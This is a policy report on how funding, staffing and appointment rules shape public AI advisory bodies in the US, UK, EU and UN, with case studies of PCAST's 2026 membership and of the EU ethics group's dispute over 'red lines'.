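# Who Pays for and Staffs Public AI Advisory Bodies, and How That Shapes Their Advice

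## What AI advisory bodies do and who pays for their work

Governments and international organisations set up public AI advisory bodies to study artificial intelligence and report back. These bodies can inform or recommend, but governments make the decisions. Members often serve without pay, and the bodies may get their staff, offices, research budgets and access to AI systems from companies, universities, charitable foundations or other states. People in AI policy continue to disagree about whether that support changes the advice, partly because the companies that build the most capable systems also hold much of the knowledge about them.

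### Three kinds of body

An advisory council is a group that a government appoints to give advice it need not follow. The best-known American example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports for the US president. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress restated in *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), within one year of a presidential committee's public report, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

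Expert panels summarise research, usually for many governments at once. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, writes for the UN's member states. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The findings cover seven areas, including the science of AI, human rights and child safety.

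A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and researches their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists AISI's work as evaluating models before and after release, doing basic safety research, and organising summits and an international scientific report. AISI shares its findings with ministers, the companies whose models it tests and, in part, the public. It also gives away tools such as Inspect, its software for running safety tests, which it invited outsiders to try in 2024. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that safety institutes generally have no direct regulatory power, though this varies by country.

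### What the work needs, and who can pay

All three kinds of body need the same few resources, but in different proportions. A council mostly needs its members' time, while a safety institute needs money, specialists and, above all, AI models to test.

| Input | What it covers | Possible payers |
|---|---|---|
| Members' time | Reading, meetings, comments on drafts | The state, through a fee; the member's employer, which goes on paying the salary; a foundation, through a grant |
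| Staff | Analysts, engineers, policy specialists | The state; a company or university that lends an employee; a foundation that funds a fellowship |
| Secretariat | Meetings, evidence-gathering, often first drafts | The host state; another government; a foundation |
| Research money | Commissioned studies, experiments, computing power | The state; a foundation; a company; another government |
| Access to AI models | Accounts, pre-release versions, technical help | Usually the company that owns the model; the state, where it buys access like any customer |

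The first row is easy to overlook because nobody bills for unpaid hours. The US Government Accountability Office counted 960 federal advisory committees in 2019, at a total cost of about $373 million, or a little under $390,000 per committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* repeats the total but complains that agencies report their costs inaccurately. A professor or an executive who serves without a fee adds nothing to the total, even though somebody still pays that person's salary.

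### One report, from appointment to publication

World leaders asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them, and it makes no policy recommendations. A payer could influence a report like this through who gets a seat, what goes on the agenda, whose evidence the writers read, who drafts the text, and what the members expect for their later careers.

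Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report, and agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until a permanent international home is found (UK government, 2025). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also signed a contract for the delivery of the 2025/2026 edition with Mila, the Montreal AI institute to which Bengio belongs. Formally, the chair rather than Britain appoints the writers and senior advisers, under the rules for the first edition in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The secretariat advises on the composition of the writing group, and governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. The second edition kept these roles. None of its 33 writers lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. Fourteen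 list a university, and most of the others list a research institute or think tank, such as Epoch AI, Forethought or the Centre for the Governance of AI. Identifying who pays for the work of this last group requires knowing who funds those organisations.

The 2025 report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their stated reasons are that evidence is most uncertain there and that the UN's panel now handles the broader concerns. The new scope is closer to the work of the British institute that staffs the secretariat. This could raise suspicion about the institute's influence, but one would expect the same overlap if the stated reasons were the real ones. Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the scope on the panel's advice.

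The writers get some of their evidence from reviewers. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on the consolidated draft. So did about thirty organisations listed as civil society, one of which is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The writers decided which comments to accept. Companies also supply evidence through their own research. Part of the report's material on AI-assisted cyberattacks is based on AI companies' security analyses, because the companies see the misuse first.

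Research on other ways of advising government suggests that industry's share of the evidence depends on who chooses the participants. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the types of sources cited in 2,664 public comments, which anyone may submit, on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical information, though it did not measure what agencies did with the comments. At hearings, by contrast, a politician picks the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the US Senate's 2023–2024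 "Oversight of AI" hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Advisory bodies are more like hearings than public comment processes because someone chooses who takes part.

A secretariat usually has most influence during drafting, but here the independent writing group wrote the text and, according to Bengio and colleagues, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The secretariat, with nine named staff at AISI and five at Mila, had a supporting role. Under the UK government's rules for the first edition, it was to collate the panel's comments, coordinate the edits that followed and advise the chair on how to suit the text to policymakers. This work still carries some influence, because merging comments from thirty countries involves many small choices about emphasis. As safeguards, the chair has the final say on wording, and a panel member who still disagrees can have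 the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix.

People's hopes for future jobs are rarely documented, and the nearest public record concerns a politician. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that 14 months had passed since he last saw privileged information, and that the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give the company an unfair advantage. It adds that it is hard to show that everything a prime minister knew is now obsolete. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise on specific UK policy. The letter deals with the knowledge he took from office, but it is much harder to examine what a person hoped for while still there. An adviser who wants to stay employable in a small field may soften a sentence even if nobody has offered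 them anything.

### Capture, subsidy and shared culture

When a payer succeeds in influencing policy, people often call it capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for cases where regulation moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore present an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, and show both that policy shifted away from it and that deliberate industry action was strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. If the allegation involves an advisory body, they must also show that its advice affected policy, because the government may have ignored it.

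Carpenter and Moss set this high bar on purpose, because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would become more and more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled the commission, but it proves only that one interested observer predicted they would. The editors also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the public benefit of regulation but don't eliminate it.

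Classical theories explain capture by self-interest, such as the desire for bribes, budgets or a better-paid job later. Two other accounts don't require that motive, and they fit advisory bodies better.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying works as a matching grant to legislators who already agree with the lobby. Every legislator cares about more issues than the office has staff time to handle, so a lobby that supplies information and labour lets its allies do more on the issues they share. This would explain why lobbyists in the US Congress spend most of their effort on allies, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. Donations also seem too small to buy votes. One careful study found that farm groups raised their campaign donations by only $180 around votes on the 1985 farm bill.

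Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week to divide between AI and housing. If a group offers to match every hour spent on AI with an hour of its own analyst's time, ten hours of the office's time will produce twenty hours of work. Progress on AI then takes half as much of the office's time, so the office will probably do more work on it. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the group has acted on the legislator's budget without changing the legislator's preferences.

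Their theory is about legislators, but it also applies to a government adviser who receives a free analyst or a donated research programme. If the gift has an effect, it is on which of the many sincere views inside government get the staff needed to become finished papers. An investigator should look for that effect, because asking whether the donor changed the adviser's mind will turn up nothing.

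Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as their own kind (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships). He thinks these influences, rather than argument or money, change regulators' minds. He draws on laboratory work for the first two. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another experiment, players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz, received better offers in an unrelated bargaining game. As an example from practice, he describes a 2010 meeting between staff setting up a new consumer protection agency and a large bank. One person there, who worked for the bank's regulator, told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" after being mistaken for a member of the consumer team.

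AI has many of the conditions that Kwak describes. The field is small, technical standing counts for a lot, and people in companies, institutes and universities often know one another. But he concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people always have several reasons for what they believe. The risk of cultural capture is therefore a good reason to take precautions, but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

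### The case for borrowing expertise

The practical argument for allowing advisers with outside ties is that governments don't know enough about AI and most experts work elsewhere. Excluding everyone with a tie would exclude much of the knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* names rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands as three features that make AI prone to capture. The same features explain why officials ask for help, and officials seem to value it. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents prized outside comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

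Strict conflict-of-interest rules also have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that committees struggle to recruit and keep good people, and blames part of this on repetitive disclosure paperwork. It also notes that during the first Trump administration, scientists with agency grants could not serve on advisory committees. The reasoning, that government money is a financial tie like any other, is not absurd, but the rule excluded people the government had already judged worth funding.

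The argument for borrowing outside expertise is strongest when the government keeps enough staff of its own to check that expertise. The argument weakens when the same outside source provides the expert, the evidence and the reviewer of both. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, advice can lean somewhat towards a payer and still leave the public better off than no advice would.

### How American law sorts advisers

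The United States has tried to address these concerns in law since 1972, longer than most countries. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, passed that year, covers most groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, unless every member is a federal officer or employee. It requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee will perform. It also calls for provisions to ensure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. The Act contains no formula for balance, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that how an agency achieves it varies from committee to committee.

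The Act is more exact about openness:

- Before it first meets, a committee must file a charter that states its purpose, its estimated yearly cost and which agency will support it.
- The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and let the public attend and submit statements. It may close a session only with written reasons.
- The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect its papers, including drafts, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law.
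- A federal official must call or approve each meeting and attend it. Except for presidential committees, that official also approves the agenda.

These duties apply to four of the five points in the life of a report: seats, agenda, evidence and drafting. The Act does not address the fifth, later careers, and it leaves a large gap at the drafting stage. The General Services Administration, which oversees the committees, concluded in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) that a subcommittee reporting to a parent committee falls outside the Act's requirements. A small working group can therefore prepare a text in private before the full committee debates it in public.

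Individual members are subject to a separate set of rules, which depend almost entirely on how the member is classified. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2026) distinguishes special government employees from representative members. A special government employee is a temporary federal official, paid or unpaid, who should serve no more than 130 days in any 365. These members owe the government their independent personal judgement, must file a financial disclosure report and take ethics training before deliberating, and remain subject to the ethics rules even on days when they do no government work. Representative members are not government employees. They speak for an outside interest, such as an industry, a trade union or an environmental group, and the department expects them to "represent a particular bias". The federal ethics rules do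 not apply to them, but the department still expects them not to misuse government resources, non-public information or their official connection.

An engineer from an AI company could serve as either a representative or a special government employee. As a representative, the engineer may openly argue the company's case, and everyone on the committee should allow for that bias. As a special government employee, the engineer may not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. If the committee discusses a contract the company has bid on, the engineer must either withdraw from the discussion (recusal) or obtain official written permission to take part despite the conflict (a waiver).

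Much AI advice never requires that choice. Broad policy that affects a large and diverse group doesn't count as a "particular matter" under the conflict law. Committee members are also exempt for matters that affect a whole industry, if their only financial interest is their job and the matter has no special effect on them or their employer. The exemption does not cover shares, so an engineer who owns stock in the company may need a waiver even if a colleague who only draws a salary does not.

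## Unpaid seats on American and British AI councils

Conflict-of-interest rules apply only to people who have already taken a seat. Who takes one depends on whom the government invites and who can afford to accept. The best-known American AI councils pay their members no fee, and the newest consists almost entirely of technology executives and investors. The record suggests that the president's choice, more than the lack of a fee, explains most of that membership, and that a fee would matter for a different and less visible group of people.

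### What an unpaid seat costs

Suppose a seat takes 15 days a year of reading, travel and meetings. A freelance expert who earns $800 a day gives up $12,000 by accepting it, while a company employee on full salary loses no income because the employer keeps paying for those 15 days. If the employee's time is also worth $800 a day, the company has in effect given the council $12,000 of labour.

Anyone invited will weigh the cost of serving against what the seat is worth to them in influence, prestige, contacts or a sense of duty. Suppose the freelancer and the employee both value the seat at $5,000. The employee accepts and the freelancer declines, although they may be equally good advisers. A fee of $500 a day would cut the freelancer's loss to $4,500, and both would accept. A fee changes who is willing to serve only by adding people like this freelancer, who want the seat but would otherwise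 lose too much income.

Employers make a similar calculation. Fifteen days is about a fifteenth of one person's working year, a far larger share of total staff time for a charity with four staff than for a company with 10,000. A large company may also want the seat because it offers early knowledge of official thinking and a chance to put the company's view. Non-payment therefore probably favours people who can afford to serve unpaid and people whose employers want them on the council. A fee would help those who can't afford to serve unpaid, but would do little to reduce the advantage of having a willing employer.

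Like company engineers, university professors draw a salary while they serve, and many universities treat public service as part of the job. The theory therefore predicts that unpaid councils will fill up with people who are rich or who have salaried jobs at organisations large enough to spare them, whether or not they work in industry. Freelancers and the staff of very small organisations would be missing.

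### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the main test case. Donald Trump re-created it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, which revoked Joe Biden's order of January 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025). Members serve "without any compensation for their work on the PCAST" but may claim travel expenses, according to the text of the new order on GovInfo, the US government's publications site. The Department of Energy funds the council and provides its administrative and technical support.

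The order allows up to 24 members, according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. Two are White House officials who co-chair the council: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has held conflict-of-interest waivers for his White House work. The president appoints the others from outside the federal government, and they are supposed to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation".

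On 25 March 2026 the White House named the first 13 outside members. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, gives each one's position:

- Five are founders or heads of large computing companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz both come from the software company Oracle.
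- Marc Andreessen runs a venture capital firm, David Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now heads a neurotechnology start-up.
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear fission and fusion companies.
- John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the only university scientist.

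At least nine of the 13 members of Trump's new science panel are billionaires, and the corporate chiefs among them are together worth more than $900 billion, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Besides its chairs, Biden's council had 19 academic researchers and nine members from industry or government. Seven of the 13 members of Trump's first council were academics.

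The members from companies are also more senior than their predecessors. Taylor found that earlier presidents, from Clinton onwards, mostly recruited chief technology officers and heads of research from industry. In Trump's first term, only two of the members from private industry were chief executives. The minutes of an April 2024 meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), list William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, among Biden's members. Trump chose Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and co-founder. Both men would keep their income while serving, but a founder has far more of his own wealth in the company's shares and more authority to speak for it. Su, who served under both presidents, was an exception to the earlier pattern.

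### Critics and defenders of the 2026 appointments

Much of the criticism concerns the lack of scientists. Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) describes an "almost complete absence" of them. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist quoted in Scientific American, complained that the council had no biologist and only one university researcher, which he thought left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. Another complaint is favouritism. A report in *Science*, excerpted in SEJ's *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, noted that the members included several of Trump's biggest political supporters from the technology industry.

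The White House presented the council as a way to stay ahead of other countries. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the White House gave the purpose as American innovation and competitiveness in critical and emerging technologies, and promised members from industry, academia and government. When the members were named, Kratsios said the council would look at how new technologies affect American workers and how the country can keep its lead. Sacks said its recommendations would help ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. People who build chips, data centres and reactors are an understandable choice for a council with that purpose.

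The critics overstate the shortage of technical knowledge. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and applied plasma physics respectively. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering. Laura Greene, a physicist who sat on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su outstanding in science and technology.

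Cooper's point about the range of expertise is harder to answer. The members know computing, quantum physics and nuclear energy very well, but Biden's White House had said its council extended to agriculture, ecology, immunology and social science. More appointments could widen the current council's range. Scientific American reported that Trump could add up to 11 people, but the two co-chairs count towards the order's limit of 24, so nine places remained, as Ars Technica also reported.

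None of this surprised Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, who told Scientific American that the council's membership has historically followed the president's priorities. E&E News' *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council* supports his view. It reported in January 2025, fourteen months before the appointments, that AI would take precedence over climate and environmental science.

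### Meetings and reports since 2025

The council showed little public activity during those fourteen months. In a February 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of who was on it or what it had done, and asked Kratsios and Sacks for a formal report on its plans (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). The White House's own summary of its science and technology achievements in 2025 did not mention the council.

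Biden took eight months to appoint most of his PCAST members, so some delay is normal. Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber reported that he named 27 people in September 2021, bringing the total to 30. The council then held public meetings and published minutes listing who attended. It was still meeting in November 2024, days before the presidential election, when its minutes recorded 27 members.

The new council received its first known assignment on AI in October 2026. Trump had set up an AI task force of cabinet officials, other appointees and White House staff, which goes by the name "Super Intelligence Task Force". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the council. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas the report should evaluate:

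- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- model control and accountability.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the next day that the meeting had set up a risk study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The task force has 120 days for its own work. If that period began at the meeting, it would end in mid-February 2027.

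The council has no biologist but has to assess biosecurity, and its members who head or founded technology companies have to assess how far companies like theirs should be held responsible for their models. However, the members don't necessarily determine what the report contains. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the council's work, and its reports are largely prepared by staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington. Those staff could consult biologists. But subcommittees can work in private, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which changes came from members and which from staff.

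The council was due to meet on 6 November to advise the task force, but the administration cancelled the meeting. Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* that the Department of Energy's website briefly listed 13 November as the new date before the department withdrew that too. The White House did not respond when asked why the meeting was cancelled, according to 华尔街见闻's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Sunil reported the cancellation alongside a fall in technology shares, while Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked it to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. Both happened that week, so the timing doesn't show which of them, if either, influenced the decision.

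In early December, the ten latest items on the White House science office's news page were dated from 22 May to 29 October 2026. They included no reports from the council and no new appointments to it. The office had published a large report on American science in July, but under its director's name. There is therefore no published advice on AI from the council to check for bias from its membership.

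Company leaders can also reach the government more directly. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the task force's chairs met them on 3 December and agreed deadlines for four central goals of a non-binding accord with the leading AI developers, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. If federal policy moves towards the companies' preferences, it will be difficult to tell how much the council influenced it.

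### Three councils with other kinds of members

The National AI Advisory Committee shows that an unpaid council can have a much more mixed membership. Under a 2020 law, it advises the president and the federal office that coordinates AI research. The Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members in April 2022 from public nominations, and a senior official thanked them for their "voluntary service". NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists 12 people from companies (including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic), one from a software trade association and seven from universities. The other seven came from non-profit organisations and a body attached to the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

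Industry therefore held just under half the seats, and the company members were mostly specialists and senior managers, such as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The professors also had interests at stake, because the committee's duties included advising on how the government should balance its AI activities and funding, and universities compete for that money.

In its first-year report of May 2023, the committee urged the government to promote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to put senior people in charge of AI across government. In 2024 the White House told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. That instruction fits the committee's advice well, but that alone doesn't show that the advice led to it.

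The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, announced in April 2024, was closer to the 2026 science council. Thirteen of its 22 members were company executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Huang and Su. The others included a state governor, a mayor, civil rights leaders and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Whether or not the seats were paid, a government fee would not have mattered to most of the executives.

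The board's main product was a November 2024 framework for using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The thirteen executives may not explain the voluntary approach, because the department had little power to impose duties on AI developers and a board of professors might well have produced something similar. The board lasted less than a year. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees.

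The British government set up the AI Council in 2019, drawing its members from companies, universities and public bodies. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired it. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and the wider use of AI, and called for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September.

The roadmap may have influenced policy, but ministers already wanted a stronger AI sector, and it gave them a detailed programme for building one. This looks more like Hall and Deardorff's subsidy than persuasion. More public investment in skills and research would have suited both companies and universities, so it is hard to tell from the advice which group had more weight. By 2023 the government had turned its attention to the risks of the most capable models. It closed the council and created a task force that soon became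 the AI Safety Institute.

### Would a fee have changed who served?

A fee changes who sits on a council only if someone would refuse to serve without it and the appointing official would choose that person. The American councils allow a rough check of each condition.

| Council | Members | University researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST, Trump's first term | 13 | 7 | 6 from industry |
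| PCAST under Biden | 28 | 19 | 9 from industry and government |
| PCAST, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 12 from industry and investment |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 | 7 | 13 from companies and a trade association; 7 from non-profits and a union body |
| AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 | 22 | 1 | 13 company executives; 8 officials and heads of civil society or research groups |

The billionaires among the 13 people appointed in 2026 would have served with or without pay. Paying every appointee $12,000 a year would cost $156,000 annually, and the billionaires would almost certainly not have noticed their share.

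A fee would probably not have brought more professors onto Trump's council. The White House's *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021), issued under Biden, has the same no-pay clause as Trump's order, almost word for word, and also leaves the Department of Energy to cover the council's costs. Nineteen academics served on those terms. Academics made up 68% of the members under Biden and 8% in March 2026, and pay cannot account for the fall because members were unpaid both times.

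Professors may have turned Trump down for political reasons, though the White House doesn't publish a list of refusals. If they did, pay wouldn't be the explanation. More than half the members of Trump's first council were academics, so some professors were willing to serve him then.

Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that the council did not include Altman, Elon Musk or anyone from Microsoft. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had both joined the Homeland Security board two years earlier. All these people could afford to serve without pay, so the 2026 council's make-up must have depended on whom the White House wanted and perhaps on who was interested.

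Comparing Biden's council with Trump's isolates the effect of appointment well because neither paid its members, but for the same reason it cannot measure the effect of pay. If the lack of a fee keeps independent experts away, it would have kept them away from both councils, and the comparison would not show it.

Pay is more likely to matter on a body like the National AI Advisory Committee, where the public nominates candidates and the department wants a range of backgrounds. The roster lists all 27 of its first members with an organisation, and none as an independent expert. This is consistent with the freelancer example, but it is weak evidence, because most AI experts have an employer and official lists tend to give an affiliation for everyone who has one. Some of the organisations, such as the non-profit AIandYou and the start-up Parity, were tiny compared with Google or Microsoft, so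 having a small employer did not rule people out.

Better evidence would come from a council that began paying its members while the same official kept choosing them. Researchers could then see whether different people applied and accepted. A cheaper method would be to ask everyone who declines a seat why they did so. Governments usually announce only the people who accept, so the public record leaves out people such as a freelancer who declined because they couldn't spare $12,000.

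Non-payment may also affect how much work members do. A department can hardly demand 15 days of careful reading from a volunteer who runs one of the world's largest companies. The less time members give, the more work falls to the council's staff. PCAST's staff come from a federally funded research centre, which should reassure people who worry about company influence over the text. On a council with donated staff, the donor's employees would do more of the drafting when members had little time.

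One reasonable argument against a fee is that it could make an adviser with little other income reluctant to displease the government that pays it. Another is its cost. At the illustrative rate, paying all 27 members of a committee would cost $324,000 a year, more than four-fifths of the average total cost of an American advisory committee in 2019. Most of that money would go to people whose employers already pay them for the time.

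Offering the fee only to members whose time nobody else covers would be much cheaper. It would cost $60,000 if five members qualified. The department would have to find out from each member who pays for their days on the council. If it published the answers, the public would learn how much time companies and universities contribute.

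## Paid and unpaid experts in the European Union

The European Union pays some of its AI advisers by the task. Experts who help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, can earn a fee for work requested by the European Commission, the EU's executive. An earlier group wrote the Commission's ethics guidelines without fees, and volunteers led the drafting of a code of practice for AI companies. Differences in the rules on company ties explain who served on each body much better than differences in pay do.

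### The High-Level Expert Group and its red lines

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. Under the Commission's general rules for expert groups, members could claim travel costs but normally received no fee. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the 52 members. Members from lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Only four members were ethics specialists, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection or civil rights.

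Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP in effect had three seats. One of its AI experts was a member, as was the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. No member was an academic expert on data protection.

The best-known dispute concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining them. After several workshops they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems disguised as something else.

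In December 2018 the group published a draft for comment that discussed these topics as "critical concerns" and no longer as prohibitions. The final guidelines of April 2019 did not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They asked developers to weigh tensions between ethical principles and document the trade-offs.

Metzinger blamed the industry members, who he said had pushed to delete the term from the whole document. He had called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" before they were published, in slides for a European Parliament event that March (Metzinger, 2019). Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the main opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

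Both witnesses wanted a stricter text, so their account is one-sided, but they agree with each other, and nobody from industry gave Klöver and Fanta a different version. Members' positions did not always follow from who employed them. Bergmann worked for a company and helped to write the red lines. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group removed a section on long-term risks such as AI systems that escape human control. The group reduced it to a footnote. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, pushed for red lines although technology companies partly funded it, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*.

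In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his broader charge of "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate ethical debate to delay regulation. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. This fits the charge, but an overloaded group with a deadline might have done the same without any lobbying.

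The law still included prohibitions despite the softer wording. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 disappointed many members, and two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. But the AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but does not cover military AI. Industry members may therefore have prevailed on the guidelines but lost much of the same argument five years later, when elected politicians decided on the law.

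### How the AI Act's scientific panel works

The Commission set stricter rules for its next group of experts in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The group is a scientific panel, provided for in the AI Act, that advises the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them from applicants to a public call. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country if suitable people apply, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. It prefers candidates of the underrepresented gender when qualifications are equal. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also asked for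 a doctorate or equivalent experience and for expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing models, cyberattacks or measuring computing power.

Independence here means only that an expert is not employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and has no contract with a provider that could affect their independence. Ordinary customer contracts, such as a chatbot subscription, are presumably allowed. The draft rules of October 2024 had required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

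Several kinds of tie therefore remain possible:

- **Former jobs.** The ban covers the time of application and the term of office, so people who have left an AI company can serve. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, are members.
- **Research money.** The declaration form asks whether the candidate, or the research body they belong to, has received support from an interested organisation in the past five years. A "yes" does not automatically disqualify anyone.
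- **Foundation grants.** Most foundations are not AI providers, so the ban does not reach them, although the form asks about support from non-profit bodies too.

The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which checks these ties for conflicts of interest and manages any it finds. A former job can also bias an expert for or against the company, since some people leave on good terms and others on bad.

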